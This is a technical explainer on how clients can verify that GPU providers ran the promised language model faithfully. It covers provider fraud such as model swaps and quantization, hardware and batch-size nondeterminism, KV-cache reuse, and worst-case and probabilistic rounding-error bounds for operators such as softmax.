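# Verifying outsourced neural-network inference on untrusted GPUs: tolerance-based checking and bitwise reproducibility

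## What a client needs to check, and why re-running the model is not enough

Verifying outsourced inference means checking that a provider ran the neural network its client paid for, on the input the client sent, with the settings the client asked for. Inference is the use of a trained model to produce outputs. Most users of large models pay a provider to run them on its graphics processors (GPUs). The client sends a request and receives an answer, but nothing in the answer shows which model produced it.

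Suppose a client wants to use an open-weight language model, one whose developer has published its weights (the numbers set during training). The model has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A common data-centre GPU holds only 80 gigabytes, so the client pays a provider by the token (the word fragment in which language models read and write) to run the model. Because the weights are public, a verifier (the client, an auditor or a paid third party) could rent other GPUs for an hour, run the model on a sample of old requests and compare the answers. But two runs often give different answers even when both are done honestly.

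### How a provider produces an answer

A neural network is a long chain of operators, such as matrix multiplications, that each turn arrays of numbers (tensors) into new ones. A kernel is the GPU program that carries out an operator, and one operator can have many kernels, written for different chips and input sizes.

A language model first processes the whole prompt in a single pass, called prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time, called decode. To avoid repeating work, the provider stores intermediate values for every earlier token in the KV cache. A verifier who already has the finished answer can skip decode and run the prompt and answer through the model together in a single prefill pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a study of checks that survive numerical noise, reports that prefill has three to five times the throughput of decode, so checking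 an answer takes less GPU time than generating it.

At each position the model computes logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step then picks a token. Many inference engines, including the open-source vLLM, add random noise to the logits and take the largest sum:

$$t = \arg\max_i\,(\ell_i + T\,g_i)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $g_i$ is a random draw from the Gumbel distribution, and $T$ is the temperature. A high temperature gives unlikely tokens more of a chance, and at zero the model always takes the token with the highest logit (greedy decoding). A pseudorandom generator computes the $g_i$ from a starting number called the seed, so anyone with the same logits, temperature and seed gets the same token.

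### What can go wrong

The crudest fraud is to run a smaller model. A model from the same family with 8 billion weights needs roughly a ninth of the arithmetic per token that the 70-billion-weight model does, and the client pays full price for worse answers. A subtler fraud is quantization, where the provider runs the right model but stores its weights in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the 70 billion weights take up about 35 gigabytes and fit on a single GPU, which generates tokens faster because it has less data to read. The loss in answer quality ranges from unmeasurable to severe. A provider can also compress the KV cache from 16 bits to 8, which halves its size and leaves room for more simultaneous customers, but causes errors, mostly in long conversations.

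A client also needs to check that the model received the input as it was sent. A provider that silently drops the early part of a long prompt saves prefill work and cache memory, and one that inserts material can sell the space. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025), which presents a verification protocol for neural networks, lists altered advertisement data among the abuses a client should fear. Input can also be altered by accident. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on a change to its programming tool Claude Code that was meant to clear old reasoning from idle sessions once. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive.

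Wrong sampling settings can change the text a great deal, but they usually save the provider no money. *API-TAIL* (2026), an audit of commercial endpoints, mentions a developer whose own service applied a presence penalty of about 1.5, which is deducted from the score of every token that has already appeared. A client who replays the answer without that penalty will see a mismatch and may suspect that the weights are wrong. Limits on answer length do save money, because they cut short generation, the expensive part of the job.

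The last possibility is a bug, which gains the provider nothing. A verifier cannot see intent, and a miscompiled kernel may leave much the same evidence as a deliberate swap.

### What tests of real services have found

Moonshot AI began testing other companies' deployments of its open-weight Kimi K2 models after users complained about tool calls, the structured requests a model generates to trigger actions in other software. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each vendor and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service. It computes an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for whether the vendor's copy calls a tool in the same cases as the official one, and the share of tool calls that have a valid format.

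In the results of 15 November 2025, Nebius scored only 50.6% on the first measure for the K2 0905 model, and Groq 69.5%. These shortfalls are smaller than they look, because the official service, run repeatedly, averaged only 84% against itself, and 76% for the K2 Thinking model. Moonshot therefore set the pass marks at 80% and 73%. On the second measure, four vendors scored between 72% and 73% for K2 0905, as did SGLang, a free inference engine that Moonshot tested alongside them, while vLLM scored 76%. This clustering suggests shared software faults more than four separate frauds. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* supports this explanation, reporting that its author's first attempt to run K2 on the stock engine came out "broken". Groq's tool calls, however, were all valid in format, and it failed only on when to make them.

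Moonshot AI later found that misused sampling settings caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores users had reported, according to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which also introduces a broader successor test. The new test includes long mathematical answers because short tests miss cache bugs and quantization damage. It takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

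A developer can also fail to notice faults in its own service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs of August and September 2025:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. It touched 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change in load balancing.
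- From 25 August, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so that Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English questions.
- A change to the sampling code in late August exposed a compiler bug in the step that finds the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes (numbers of requests processed together) it could lose the most probable token altogether.

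User complaints began in early August, but Anthropic opened its investigation only at the end of the month. Its benchmarks had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. The third bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, and the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Its customers could not check this claim because they did not have the weights to run the model themselves.

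Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (9 November 2026) is the most recent broad test. It covers 103 endpoints, each of which is one provider's service for one model, and compares them with copies of the models that Artificial Analysis hosts itself. It found 24 endpoints below the reference by a statistically clear margin. All 22 endpoints for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were in line with the reference, while 10 of the 26 for GLM-5.3 fell short. The usual causes were caps on output length, shorter reasoning, mishandled tool calls and request timeouts. On a test of scientific reasoning, a GLM-5.3 endpoint with a cap of 16,384 tokens scored 7.6%, against 63.6% for the reference.

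Quantization had little effect on these accuracy scores. The reference copy of GLM-5.3 Flash uses 8-bit weights, and the three endpoints serving 4-bit weights scored between 97.2% and 104.2% of the reference score. A provider who promised 8-bit weights but served 4-bit weights would therefore pass. A client who wants to know which computation ran needs a different kind of test, because accuracy tests only measure how good the answers are.

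A provider can also run a defective model file faithfully, which would pass any check on the computation but return nonsense. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 quantized and 16-bit model files from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models locally, and found seven that could solve almost none of a set of coding tasks. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and all five matched the published files exactly.

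### Rounding, and what it does to a second run

Computers store most real numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. FP32, the 32-bit format, keeps 24 significant binary digits, and bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps 8. A result that does not fit gets rounded to the nearest number that does. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 gives 256, because 257 needs nine binary digits.

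The unit roundoff, written $u$, is the largest relative error that one correct rounding can introduce. A single addition or multiplication returns the true result times $(1+\delta)$, where $|\delta| \le u$ if the result stays within the format's normal range. The value of $u$ is $2^{-24}$ (about one part in 17 million) for FP32 and $2^{-8}$ (one part in 256) for bfloat16.

An operator may add thousands of products, and the rounded total depends on the order of addition, which varies with the GPU, the kernel and the number of other requests in progress. The differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, they can change which one is chosen, and every later token is then computed from different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times through the same engine with greedy decoding, produced 80 distinct answers. A client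 that re-ran the model and required identical text would therefore often reject answers from honest providers.

### What a commitment fixes

Before anyone can check a computation, the parties need a fixed record of what the provider claims to have done. They use a cryptographic hash, a function that turns data of any length into a short string (256 bits in the common SHA-256). Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so a published hash works as a commitment, meaning the provider cannot later swap the data it was computed from.

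For data as large as a model's weights, the owner builds a Merkle tree. The owner hashes each tensor, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. A change to any tensor changes the root. To prove that one tensor out of 1,024 belongs to a given root, the owner needs to supply only that tensor and ten hashes, one for each level of the tree.

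In the protocol of Yao and colleagues the provider publishes

$$C_0 = H(r_w \,\|\, r_g \,\|\, H(x) \,\|\, H(y) \,\|\, \text{meta})$$

where $H$ is SHA-256, the bars join strings end to end, $r_w$ is the Merkle root of the weights and $r_g$ that of the network's operators and their connections. $x$ is the input and $y$ the output. The last item records the type of device, the kernel versions, the number formats and the period during which others may object.

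Once $C_0$ is on record, the provider cannot answer a complaint by claiming that the deal was for another model or that the prompt was different. But $C_0$ does not prove that $y$ came from running those weights on $x$. A dishonest provider can hash the correct weights, which anyone can download, then run a model a tenth of the size and commit to its output. That commitment is a specific false claim that recomputation can expose. The provider can still dispute anything left out of the hash, so a client who cares about the temperature and seed should check that they are included.

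The hash must also cover the file that runs. Developers increasingly sign their full-precision weights, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that many users run a quantized file that somebody else made, and that the signature does not determine which quantized file is the right one. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantized files. None recorded the compiler, processor type and floating-point settings used for the conversion, so under the paper's protocol no outsider could rebuild any of the files bit for bit from the record alone.

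### Scores, false positives and AUC

A hash can't show how close two results are, because changing the last bit of one number produces an unrelated hash. A verifier that wants to allow for rounding therefore needs a score that measures how far the provider's values are from its own, and a threshold above which it flags the run. An honest run that scores above the threshold is a false positive. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an audit of 10,000 honest answers produces about 100 false accusations, which matters if each one costs the provider a deposit.

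Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots cheats caught against false positives as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than random guessing. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a simple classifier that used only the returned text separated 8-bit from 16-bit versions of Llama-3 70B with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC on the 8-billion-weight version was 0.45. A high AUC can still hide poor performance at the strict thresholds a payment system would need, so Karvonen and colleagues also plot their AUC at a false-positive rate of 1%.

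### Tolerance or identical bits

One approach accepts numerical variation within set limits. Yao and colleagues argue that neural networks are robust to small rounding differences and that users rarely care about the last bit, so an output should count as correct if it falls within the error that floating-point arithmetic can explain. Their main reason is that providers can keep using the fast kernels that chip makers supply and whatever GPUs are on the market. They argue that forcing every machine to add numbers in the same order would mean discarding mature software and redesigning much of it by hand.

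The other approach is to remove the variation, so that any difference proves a deviation. Liu and Tsai argue for this in checking quantized files, and the same reasoning applies to inference. If honest work can produce only one result, a mismatch cannot be a false positive, and a cheat cannot pass off tampering as normal variation. When they instead allowed for honest variation between conversion environments, tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could go undetected, and their statistical tests missed an edit aimed at one sensitive part of the model. Karvonen and colleagues agree that checking is simple if the model, software and device are all fixed, since one re-run and an equality test are enough. They doubt that real deployments, with their mixed GPUs and custom kernels, will often meet that condition.

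Both approaches normally require the verifier to have the weights. Yao and colleagues designed theirs for open models, but suggest that the owner of a closed model could open its commitments to selected auditors. Verifiers without such access must rely on zero-knowledge proofs or trusted hardware if the provider cooperates, and on the returned text if it does not. For example, *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) sends the same constrained prompt many times and estimates the model's probabilities by counting the answers.

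## Why the same model gives different numbers on different hardware

The order of addition matters even in a sum as short as 256 + 1 + 1. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, because 257 lies halfway between two neighbouring bfloat16 numbers, 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties picks the one whose last binary digit is 0. Adding the second 1 gives 256 again. If the computer adds the two ones first, it gets the correct answer:

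$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258$$

Mathematicians call this property non-associativity.

Kernels avoid errors this large by keeping running totals in FP32 and rounding to bfloat16 only when they store a result. Near 257, FP32 numbers are about 0.00003 apart. But two orders of addition may give totals just below and just above 257, and the kernel stores one as 256 and the other as 258. A difference in the last digit of an FP32 total can therefore become a full bfloat16 step in the input to the next operator.

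### A matrix multiplication on a GPU

Each number in the output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products, often thousands of them. The GPU computes these sums in tensor cores, circuits built for multiplying small blocks of numbers. In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) fed these circuits specially chosen inputs to work out how they round, then checked software models of the circuits against real chips on millions of random inputs.

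For 16-bit inputs, NVIDIA's V100 adds four products to the running total at a time, the A100 eight, and the H100 and B200 sixteen. A sum of 4,096 products takes 1,024 steps on a V100 and 256 on an H100. At each step, the circuit lines the numbers up with the largest one and cuts off any digits below a fixed position. The H100 keeps two more binary digits than FP32 has, the A100 one more, and the V100 none. On the V100, Khattak and Mikaitis added two products of $2^{-23}$ to a product of 2.25. The small products changed the result when the chip had computed 2.25 as 1.5 × 1.5, but were lost when it had computed it as 1 × 2.25. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) shows that AMD's chips add and round differently from NVIDIA's.

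Above the level of a single tensor-core instruction, software sets the order of the additions. A kernel cuts the output into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to one of the GPU's cores. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of an output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers. Tiles of 128 by 128 would occupy only 64 of an H100's 132 cores. To use the rest, a kernel can divide each sum among several cores and then add their partial sums. This method, called split-K, changes how the additions are grouped. If every step rounded to bfloat16, one core adding 256, 1, 1 and 1 in order would get 256, while two cores adding two numbers each would get 256 and 2, which sum to 258.

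The choice of kernel varies with the GPU. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tried an autotuner, a program that times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. It chose the same version on the A100, L40S and H100 for only three of nine matrix sizes. When they repeated the search on one GPU, the choice changed for one of the nine sizes, because the fastest versions were so close in speed that measurement noise affected which one ranked first. They also ran seven FP32 matrix multiplications through cuBLAS, an NVIDIA library that picks kernels by undocumented rules, and none gave the same bits on all three GPUs.

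A software update can also change the numbers. The cuBLAS manual, as quoted in the NVIDIA forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, guarantees identical bits only for the same library version on GPUs with the same architecture and number of cores. NVIDIA also warns in its documentation that results may change with the number of threads or how a matrix is laid out in memory. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming toolkit, changed the internal values of a 7-billion-weight model by 1 to 5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on an A100.

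Large models can also give different numbers because several GPUs share the work. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* that some matrices can be cut so that each GPU computes whole output numbers, which leaves the sums intact. For other matrices, each GPU computes part of every sum, and the GPUs then add their parts together. Moving a model from two GPUs to four therefore regroups those sums. Pipeline parallelism, where each GPU holds complete layers and passes its results on, does not affect the sums.

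### Attention and approximate functions

Attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it. It sums over the tokens in the text, so the grouping of the sums depends on how the inference engine divides the text. Thinking Machines describes a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens. A text of 128 tokens fills four blocks. But if 80 of those tokens are already in the KV cache and the kernel handles the 48 new ones separately, it needs three blocks for the old tokens and two for the new, so the sum is split into five parts instead of four.

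Differences also arise in functions such as exponentials and sines, because the IEEE 754 floating-point standard fixes the results of basic arithmetic but not of these functions. NVIDIA's chips compute exponentials, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots using built-in tables that vary between chip generations. Cankaya found results up to two units in the last place away from the correctly rounded value. Attention uses exponentials to turn scores into weights, and normalization layers use the reciprocal square root to keep values in a steady range, so these small errors arise in every layer.

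### Random order and hidden conditions

One possible source of variation is the GPU's parallelism. Suppose 100 cores each add a number to the same place in memory as soon as they are ready. If these additions are atomic, the hardware ensures that every number is included, but the order depends on which core finishes first. That order changes from run to run, and nobody can reproduce it afterwards.

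*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the variation in language models to how the GPU schedules its threads. Thinking Machines argues that this misses the main cause. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits every time. Kernels can combine partial sums in a fixed order with little loss of speed, so running a language model usually involves no atomic additions. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a study of automatically written kernels, also describes atomic additions as uncommon in inference.

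Cankaya's tests support Thinking Machines' explanation. Across several model families and number formats, the only genuine randomness came from kernels that unpack weights stored as integers. Qwen3 8B with weights in GPTQ, one such format, gave different results on repeated runs with the ExLlama kernel but identical results with the Marlin kernel. A provider using ExLlama could not reproduce its own output, no matter how carefully it kept records.

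With that exception, the computation is deterministic, but it depends on conditions the client does not see. Of these, batch size changes most often. A server processes requests together as they arrive, which *LLM-42* (2026) calls dynamic batching, and the number of requests sets the shape of the matrices. The shape determines the tiles, the tensor-core instructions and whether the kernel splits its sums. A user who sends the same prompt twice may share the GPU with three other requests the first time and thirty the second. Thinking Machines attributes most of the variation in served models to such changes in load, which would have the same effect on CPUs.

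In Cankaya's experiments, the number of other requests in the batch could change the result, but their contents never did. Some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, gave identical output, and in prefill the batch size had no effect for texts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

Thinking Machines ran the experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, which produced 80 distinct answers. The company asked Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion weights, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". More splits followed, and the most common answer appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. With kernels that add numbers in the same order at every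 batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, which is strong evidence that batch size caused the differences.

### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

Under greedy decoding, a rounding error changes the chosen token only if it reverses the order of the two highest logits. Cooper and colleagues compared the gap between those logits with how much that gap shifts between GPUs. In bfloat16 the median shift was 0.063. The median gap was far larger, between 4 and 19 depending on the model, but about 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1.

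Long answers contain many such positions. If each token has a probability $p$ of changing, the probability that an answer of $L$ tokens changes somewhere is

$$1 - (1-p)^L$$

Roughly 0.6% of positions have a gap smaller than the median shift, and half of all shifts only widen the gap, so $p$ is about 0.3%. A 1,000-token answer then has a 95% chance of changing. In the actual tests, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs, depending on the model and the benchmark. For small gaps, the share of positions at risk is proportional to the size of the shift, so ten times more precision reduces the number of changed tokens about tenfold, but never to zero.

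Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found the same pattern when they used the same GPU and changed only the number format, from bfloat16 to FP16, a 16-bit format with three more bits of precision. With TinyLlama, a small model, 59 of 100 prompts produced different text. In 30 of those, the top two tokens had exactly equal bfloat16 scores at the point where the texts diverged. The rounding error accumulated inside the network was no larger at steps where the token changed than at steps where it did not.

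Differences in generated text may not affect whether it works. On a set of coding problems, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical programs in the two formats only 26% of the time, but in 98% of the pairs, both programs passed the tests or both failed.

Numerical differences also affect sampling at higher temperatures, because they change the token probabilities. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) repeated prompts on a single GPU while changing the other requests in the batch. On three NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei Ascend chip, probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The formula that turns logits into probabilities explains this pattern, because a small shift $d$ in a token's logit relative to the others changes its probability $q$ by about $q(1-q)d$.

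Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on whole benchmarks by running four models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes long chains of thought before it answers, was the most affected. In bfloat16, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations, and the length of its answer to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens on average. In FP32, both figures were zero. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gives shorter answers, the standard deviations in bfloat16 were only 1.7 points and 211 tokens.

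The accuracy figure looks worse than it is because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same reasoning model's accuracy varied by about one point. Yet more than 90% of its MATH500 answers differed in at least one token between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

A mismatch can also come from the prompt rather than the arithmetic. The standard prompt format for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. Cooper and colleagues found that when test runs spanned two days, this could make up to 37.6% of prompts appear to diverge between GPUs, when none would have on a single day. A verifier needs the exact tokens that the provider fed to the model, including any that the provider's software added.

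### Which causes are largest

Cankaya ranks the causes roughly by how far they move a model's internal values and token probabilities:

1. The number format, including quantization, has the largest effect.
2. Next comes the attention kernel.
3. The model of GPU follows.
4. Batch size, tensor parallelism and the choice between prefill and decode have the smallest effects.

Batch size is near the bottom, but it causes most of the variation in a served model's outputs because it changes from moment to moment, while a provider's GPUs and software stay the same for weeks.

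This ranking is encouraging for tolerance-based checks because quantization, which a client has reason to look for, tends to change the results more than an honest change of GPU does. However, the ranking doesn't include a figure for each cause, and it omits library versions, which have a considerable effect of 1 to 5%. Cankaya also found that differences from separate causes roughly add up. A verifier with a different GPU, a different attention kernel and an older library could therefore get results much further from an honest provider's than any one of these changes would suggest.

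### What the server remembers

Many servers keep the KV cache after a request ends and reuse it when a later request begins with the same text. This saves a lot of computation for agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly and resend the whole conversation each time. Reuse also makes an answer depend on what the server did before.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect. The study used greedy decoding and sent one request at a time, so the number of simultaneous requests could not vary. It ran 80 multi-turn conversations in which a model used software tools. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability, in all ten combinations of model, engine and weight format.

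For Qwen2.5-7B on the llama.cpp engine, turning on cache reuse changed the output in 37.4% of conversations with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with 4-bit weights. This is probably because the cache holds values computed one token at a time during decode, while a server without it recomputes those values in bulk during prefill, using different kernels. A verifier that checks a finished answer in one prefill pass creates the same mismatch.

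Quantization appears to make this worse by enlarging the numerical shifts rather than by producing more near-ties. The share of near-ties stayed at about 0.6% of tokens, while the median shift between the two leading logits rose from 0.028 at 16 bits to 0.16 at 4 bits. When the experimenters converted the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits and ran them through the 16-bit kernels, the share of changed conversations fell to 33.4%. Most of the increase in changed conversations therefore came from how llama.cpp computes with 4-bit weights, and other engines may behave differently.

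Answers to single questions were much less sensitive to reuse at 16 bits. On school mathematics problems, reuse changed 3.5% of answers with 16-bit weights and between 41.5% and 48% with quantized weights. It had no detectable effect on accuracy. Of the 20 answers whose correctness changed, 13 were right only with reuse and seven only without it.

When the experimenters restored the cache to a known state, each request again gave exactly the same output every time. The output therefore also depends on the state of the cache, which a client cannot work out from the request. llama.cpp reports with each response how many tokens it took from the cache, but the version of vLLM in the study left that field empty.

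## Worst-case rounding bounds for a single operator

A verifier often cannot learn the order in which a provider's GPU added its numbers, but it can calculate how far the result could be from the exact answer in any order. Yao and colleagues do this for each operator separately in TAO, which they first posted in October 2025 as NAO. For every number $\hat y$ that an operator outputs, their software computes a tolerance $\tau$ from the operator's inputs, so that the exact result should lie between $\hat y-\tau$ and $\hat y+\tau$. If a provider's number is further from the exact result than rounding could cause, the provider ran something else or made a mistake.

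### The bound for a sum

The derivation starts from the rounding rule for a single operation:

$$\mathrm{fl}(x\circ y) = (x\circ y)(1+\delta), \qquad |\delta|\le u$$

Here $\mathrm{fl}$ stands for the computed result and $\circ$ for addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Adding three numbers from left to right takes two additions, so the computed sum is

$$\hat s = \big((x_1+x_2)(1+\delta_1)+x_3\big)(1+\delta_2) = (x_1+x_2)(1+\delta_1)(1+\delta_2)+x_3(1+\delta_2)$$

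In a sum of $n$ numbers, each number picks up one such factor for every addition it goes through, and none goes through more than $n-1$. The product of $k$ factors is largest when every $\delta$ equals $u$, and then

$$(1+u)^k \le e^{ku} \le \frac{1}{1-ku} = 1+\frac{ku}{1-ku}$$

provided that $ku<1$. The smallest possible product is $(1-u)^k$, which is at least $1-ku$. The product therefore differs from 1 by at most $\gamma_k = ku/(1-ku)$, which is barely more than $ku$ when $ku$ is small. Adding up the errors of all the numbers gives the deterministic bound:

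$$|\hat s - s| \le \gamma_{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^n |x_i|$$

No order of addition puts a number through more than $n-1$ additions, so the bound holds for every tile size and every way of splitting the sum among cores. But it is loose for kernels that put each number through far fewer additions. If a kernel added 4,096 numbers in pairs, then added the results in pairs, and so on, each number would go through only 12 additions, and the bound could be about 340 times smaller.

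For $n=4{,}096$ in FP32, $\gamma_{n-1}$ is about $2.4\times10^{-4}$. Suppose each number is randomly 1 or −1. The absolute values add up to 4,096, so the error is at most 1. Most of the terms cancel, so the sum is typically around 64 in size, and the tolerance is 1.6% of the result. If all the numbers were 1, the same tolerance would be only 0.024% of the result.

In bfloat16, where $u$ is 1/256, the condition $ku<1$ fails for sums of more than 256 numbers, so the formula gives no bound. Kernels avoid this by keeping running totals in FP32.

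### A smaller bound, if errors behave like random numbers

An error as large as the deterministic bound would require nearly every rounding to be as bad as possible and to push in the same direction. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, instead treat the $\delta$s as independent random variables with mean zero. They take the logarithm of the product of $n$ factors, which turns it into a sum of $n$ small independent terms. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far such a sum can stray from its mean, then shows that the product differs from 1 by at most

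$$\tilde\gamma_n(\lambda) = \exp\!\left(\lambda\sqrt n\,u+\frac{nu^2}{1-u}\right)-1 \approx \lambda\sqrt n\,u$$

with a probability of at least $1-2e^{-\lambda^2(1-u)^2/2}$. The verifier chooses $\lambda$, and a larger value gives a wider tolerance that fails less often. Yao and colleagues use $\lambda=4$, for which the probability is 99.93%. For 4,096 numbers in FP32, the multiplier of $\sum|x_i|$ falls from $2.4\times10^{-4}$ to about $1.5\times10^{-5}$, a sixteenth of the deterministic value. They prefer this version because the deterministic one leaves an attacker much more room.

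The theorem's 99.93% probability covers one product of factors, which is the error in a single $x_i$, but Yao and colleagues apply it to the whole sum, which contains $n$ such products. Higham and Mary add up the chances that each product fails, and for $n=4{,}096$ and $\lambda=4$ their lower bound on the probability for the whole sum is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

A different proof closes most of the gap. Ignoring terms of order $u^2$, the total error is $\sum_k s_k\delta_k$, where the $s_k$ are the partial sums. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation Algorithms* (2021) limits it to about

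$$u\sqrt{2\ln(2/\eta)}\,\Big(\sum_{k=2}^n s_k^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

with a single failure probability $\eta$ for the whole sum. No partial sum can be larger than $\sum|x_i|$, and for $\eta=0.067\%$ the first square root equals 4. The result is therefore at most $4u\sqrt{n-1}\sum|x_i|$, the same limit that Yao and colleagues use.

The assumption about the errors is harder to defend, because ordinary rounding is not random. Higham and Mary write that their model is "clearly not always realistic". Some operations have no rounding error, repeated operands give repeated errors, and each error depends on earlier ones through the running total. *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis*, by Connolly, Higham and Mary, proves the zero-mean property for stochastic rounding, which picks the upper or lower neighbour at random. There is no such proof for ordinary round-to-nearest arithmetic.

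The assumption of independent errors is least reliable for long sums of positive numbers. In experiments, Ipsen and Zhou (2019, *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products*) found that a bound based on this assumption stopped holding for long vectors without negative entries. If a kernel keeps adding 1 to a bfloat16 total of 256, for example, every addition loses exactly 1, so the errors accumulate instead of cancelling.

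For numbers that average close to zero, however, the probabilistic bound is looser than necessary. Higham and Mary later showed that the bound can then shrink from order $\sqrt n\,u$ to order $u$. This helps explain why measured differences between GPUs are usually far below even the $\sqrt n\,u$ bound.

### Softmax, line by line

Most operators do more than add. Softmax, which attention uses to turn a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, consists of a maximum, a subtraction, an exponential, a sum and a division. TAO has a template for it that tracks the error through these steps. At each step the template adds the propagated error, which earlier steps have already caused, to the fresh error from the step's own rounding. For a step that computes $f$ from inputs $x_i$ with errors $\varepsilon_{x_i}$, the rule is

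$$\varepsilon_f \le \underbrace{\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|\varepsilon_{x_i}}_{\text{propagated}}+\underbrace{u\,|f|}_{\text{fresh}}$$

with a larger fresh term for sums and for functions such as exponentials. For softmax the steps are:

1. **Maximum, $m=\max_j x_j$.** Finding the largest score takes only comparisons, so it causes no error.
2. **Subtraction, $z_i=x_i-m$.** This keeps the exponentials from overflowing. The operator's inputs count as exact, so there is only fresh error, for which the template allows $\varepsilon_{z_i}\le u(|x_i|+|m|)$. That is generous, since one subtraction has an error of at most $u|z_i|$.
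3. **Exponential, $e_i=\exp(z_i)$.** The derivative of the exponential is the exponential itself, so the propagated error is $e_i\varepsilon_{z_i}$. The fresh error is $2u\,e_i$.
4. **Sum, $S=\sum_j e_j$.** The propagated error is $(1+\tilde\gamma_{n-1})\sum_j\varepsilon_{e_j}$, and the fresh error is $\tilde\gamma_{n-1}\sum_j e_j$.
5. **Division, $y_i=e_i/S$.** The errors in $e_i$ and $S$ both propagate, giving $\varepsilon_{e_i}/S+e_i\varepsilon_S/S^2$. The fresh error is $u\,y_i$.

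Suppose 4,096 scores lie between −10 and 10, with a maximum of 10, and token $i$ has a score of 8. The subtraction contributes up to $18u$ and the exponential $2u$, so $e_i$ has a relative error of at most $20u$. The other exponentials can have relative errors of up to $22u$, which pass into $S$, and the addition contributes another $256u$. The final weight then has a relative error of at most $20u+278u+u=299u$, or about $1.8\times10^{-5}$, mostly from adding up the exponentials. With the deterministic bound, the total would be about $4{,}138u$, or $2.5\times10^{-4}$.

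Yao and colleagues wrote similar templates for 35 other operators, including matrix multiplication, convolution and the normalization layers. Operators that only move data, such as slicing or joining tensors, get a tolerance of zero.

For functions such as exponentials, the templates rely on the chip maker's stated accuracy. Cankaya found an error of two units in the last place, which is up to $4u$ in FP32. Correct rounding itself adds up to another $u$, so the total can reach $5u$, but the allowance is $2u$. The shortfall hardly matters in a sum of 4,096 terms, but could matter when an operator computes only exponentials.

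### Why the bounds stop at one operator

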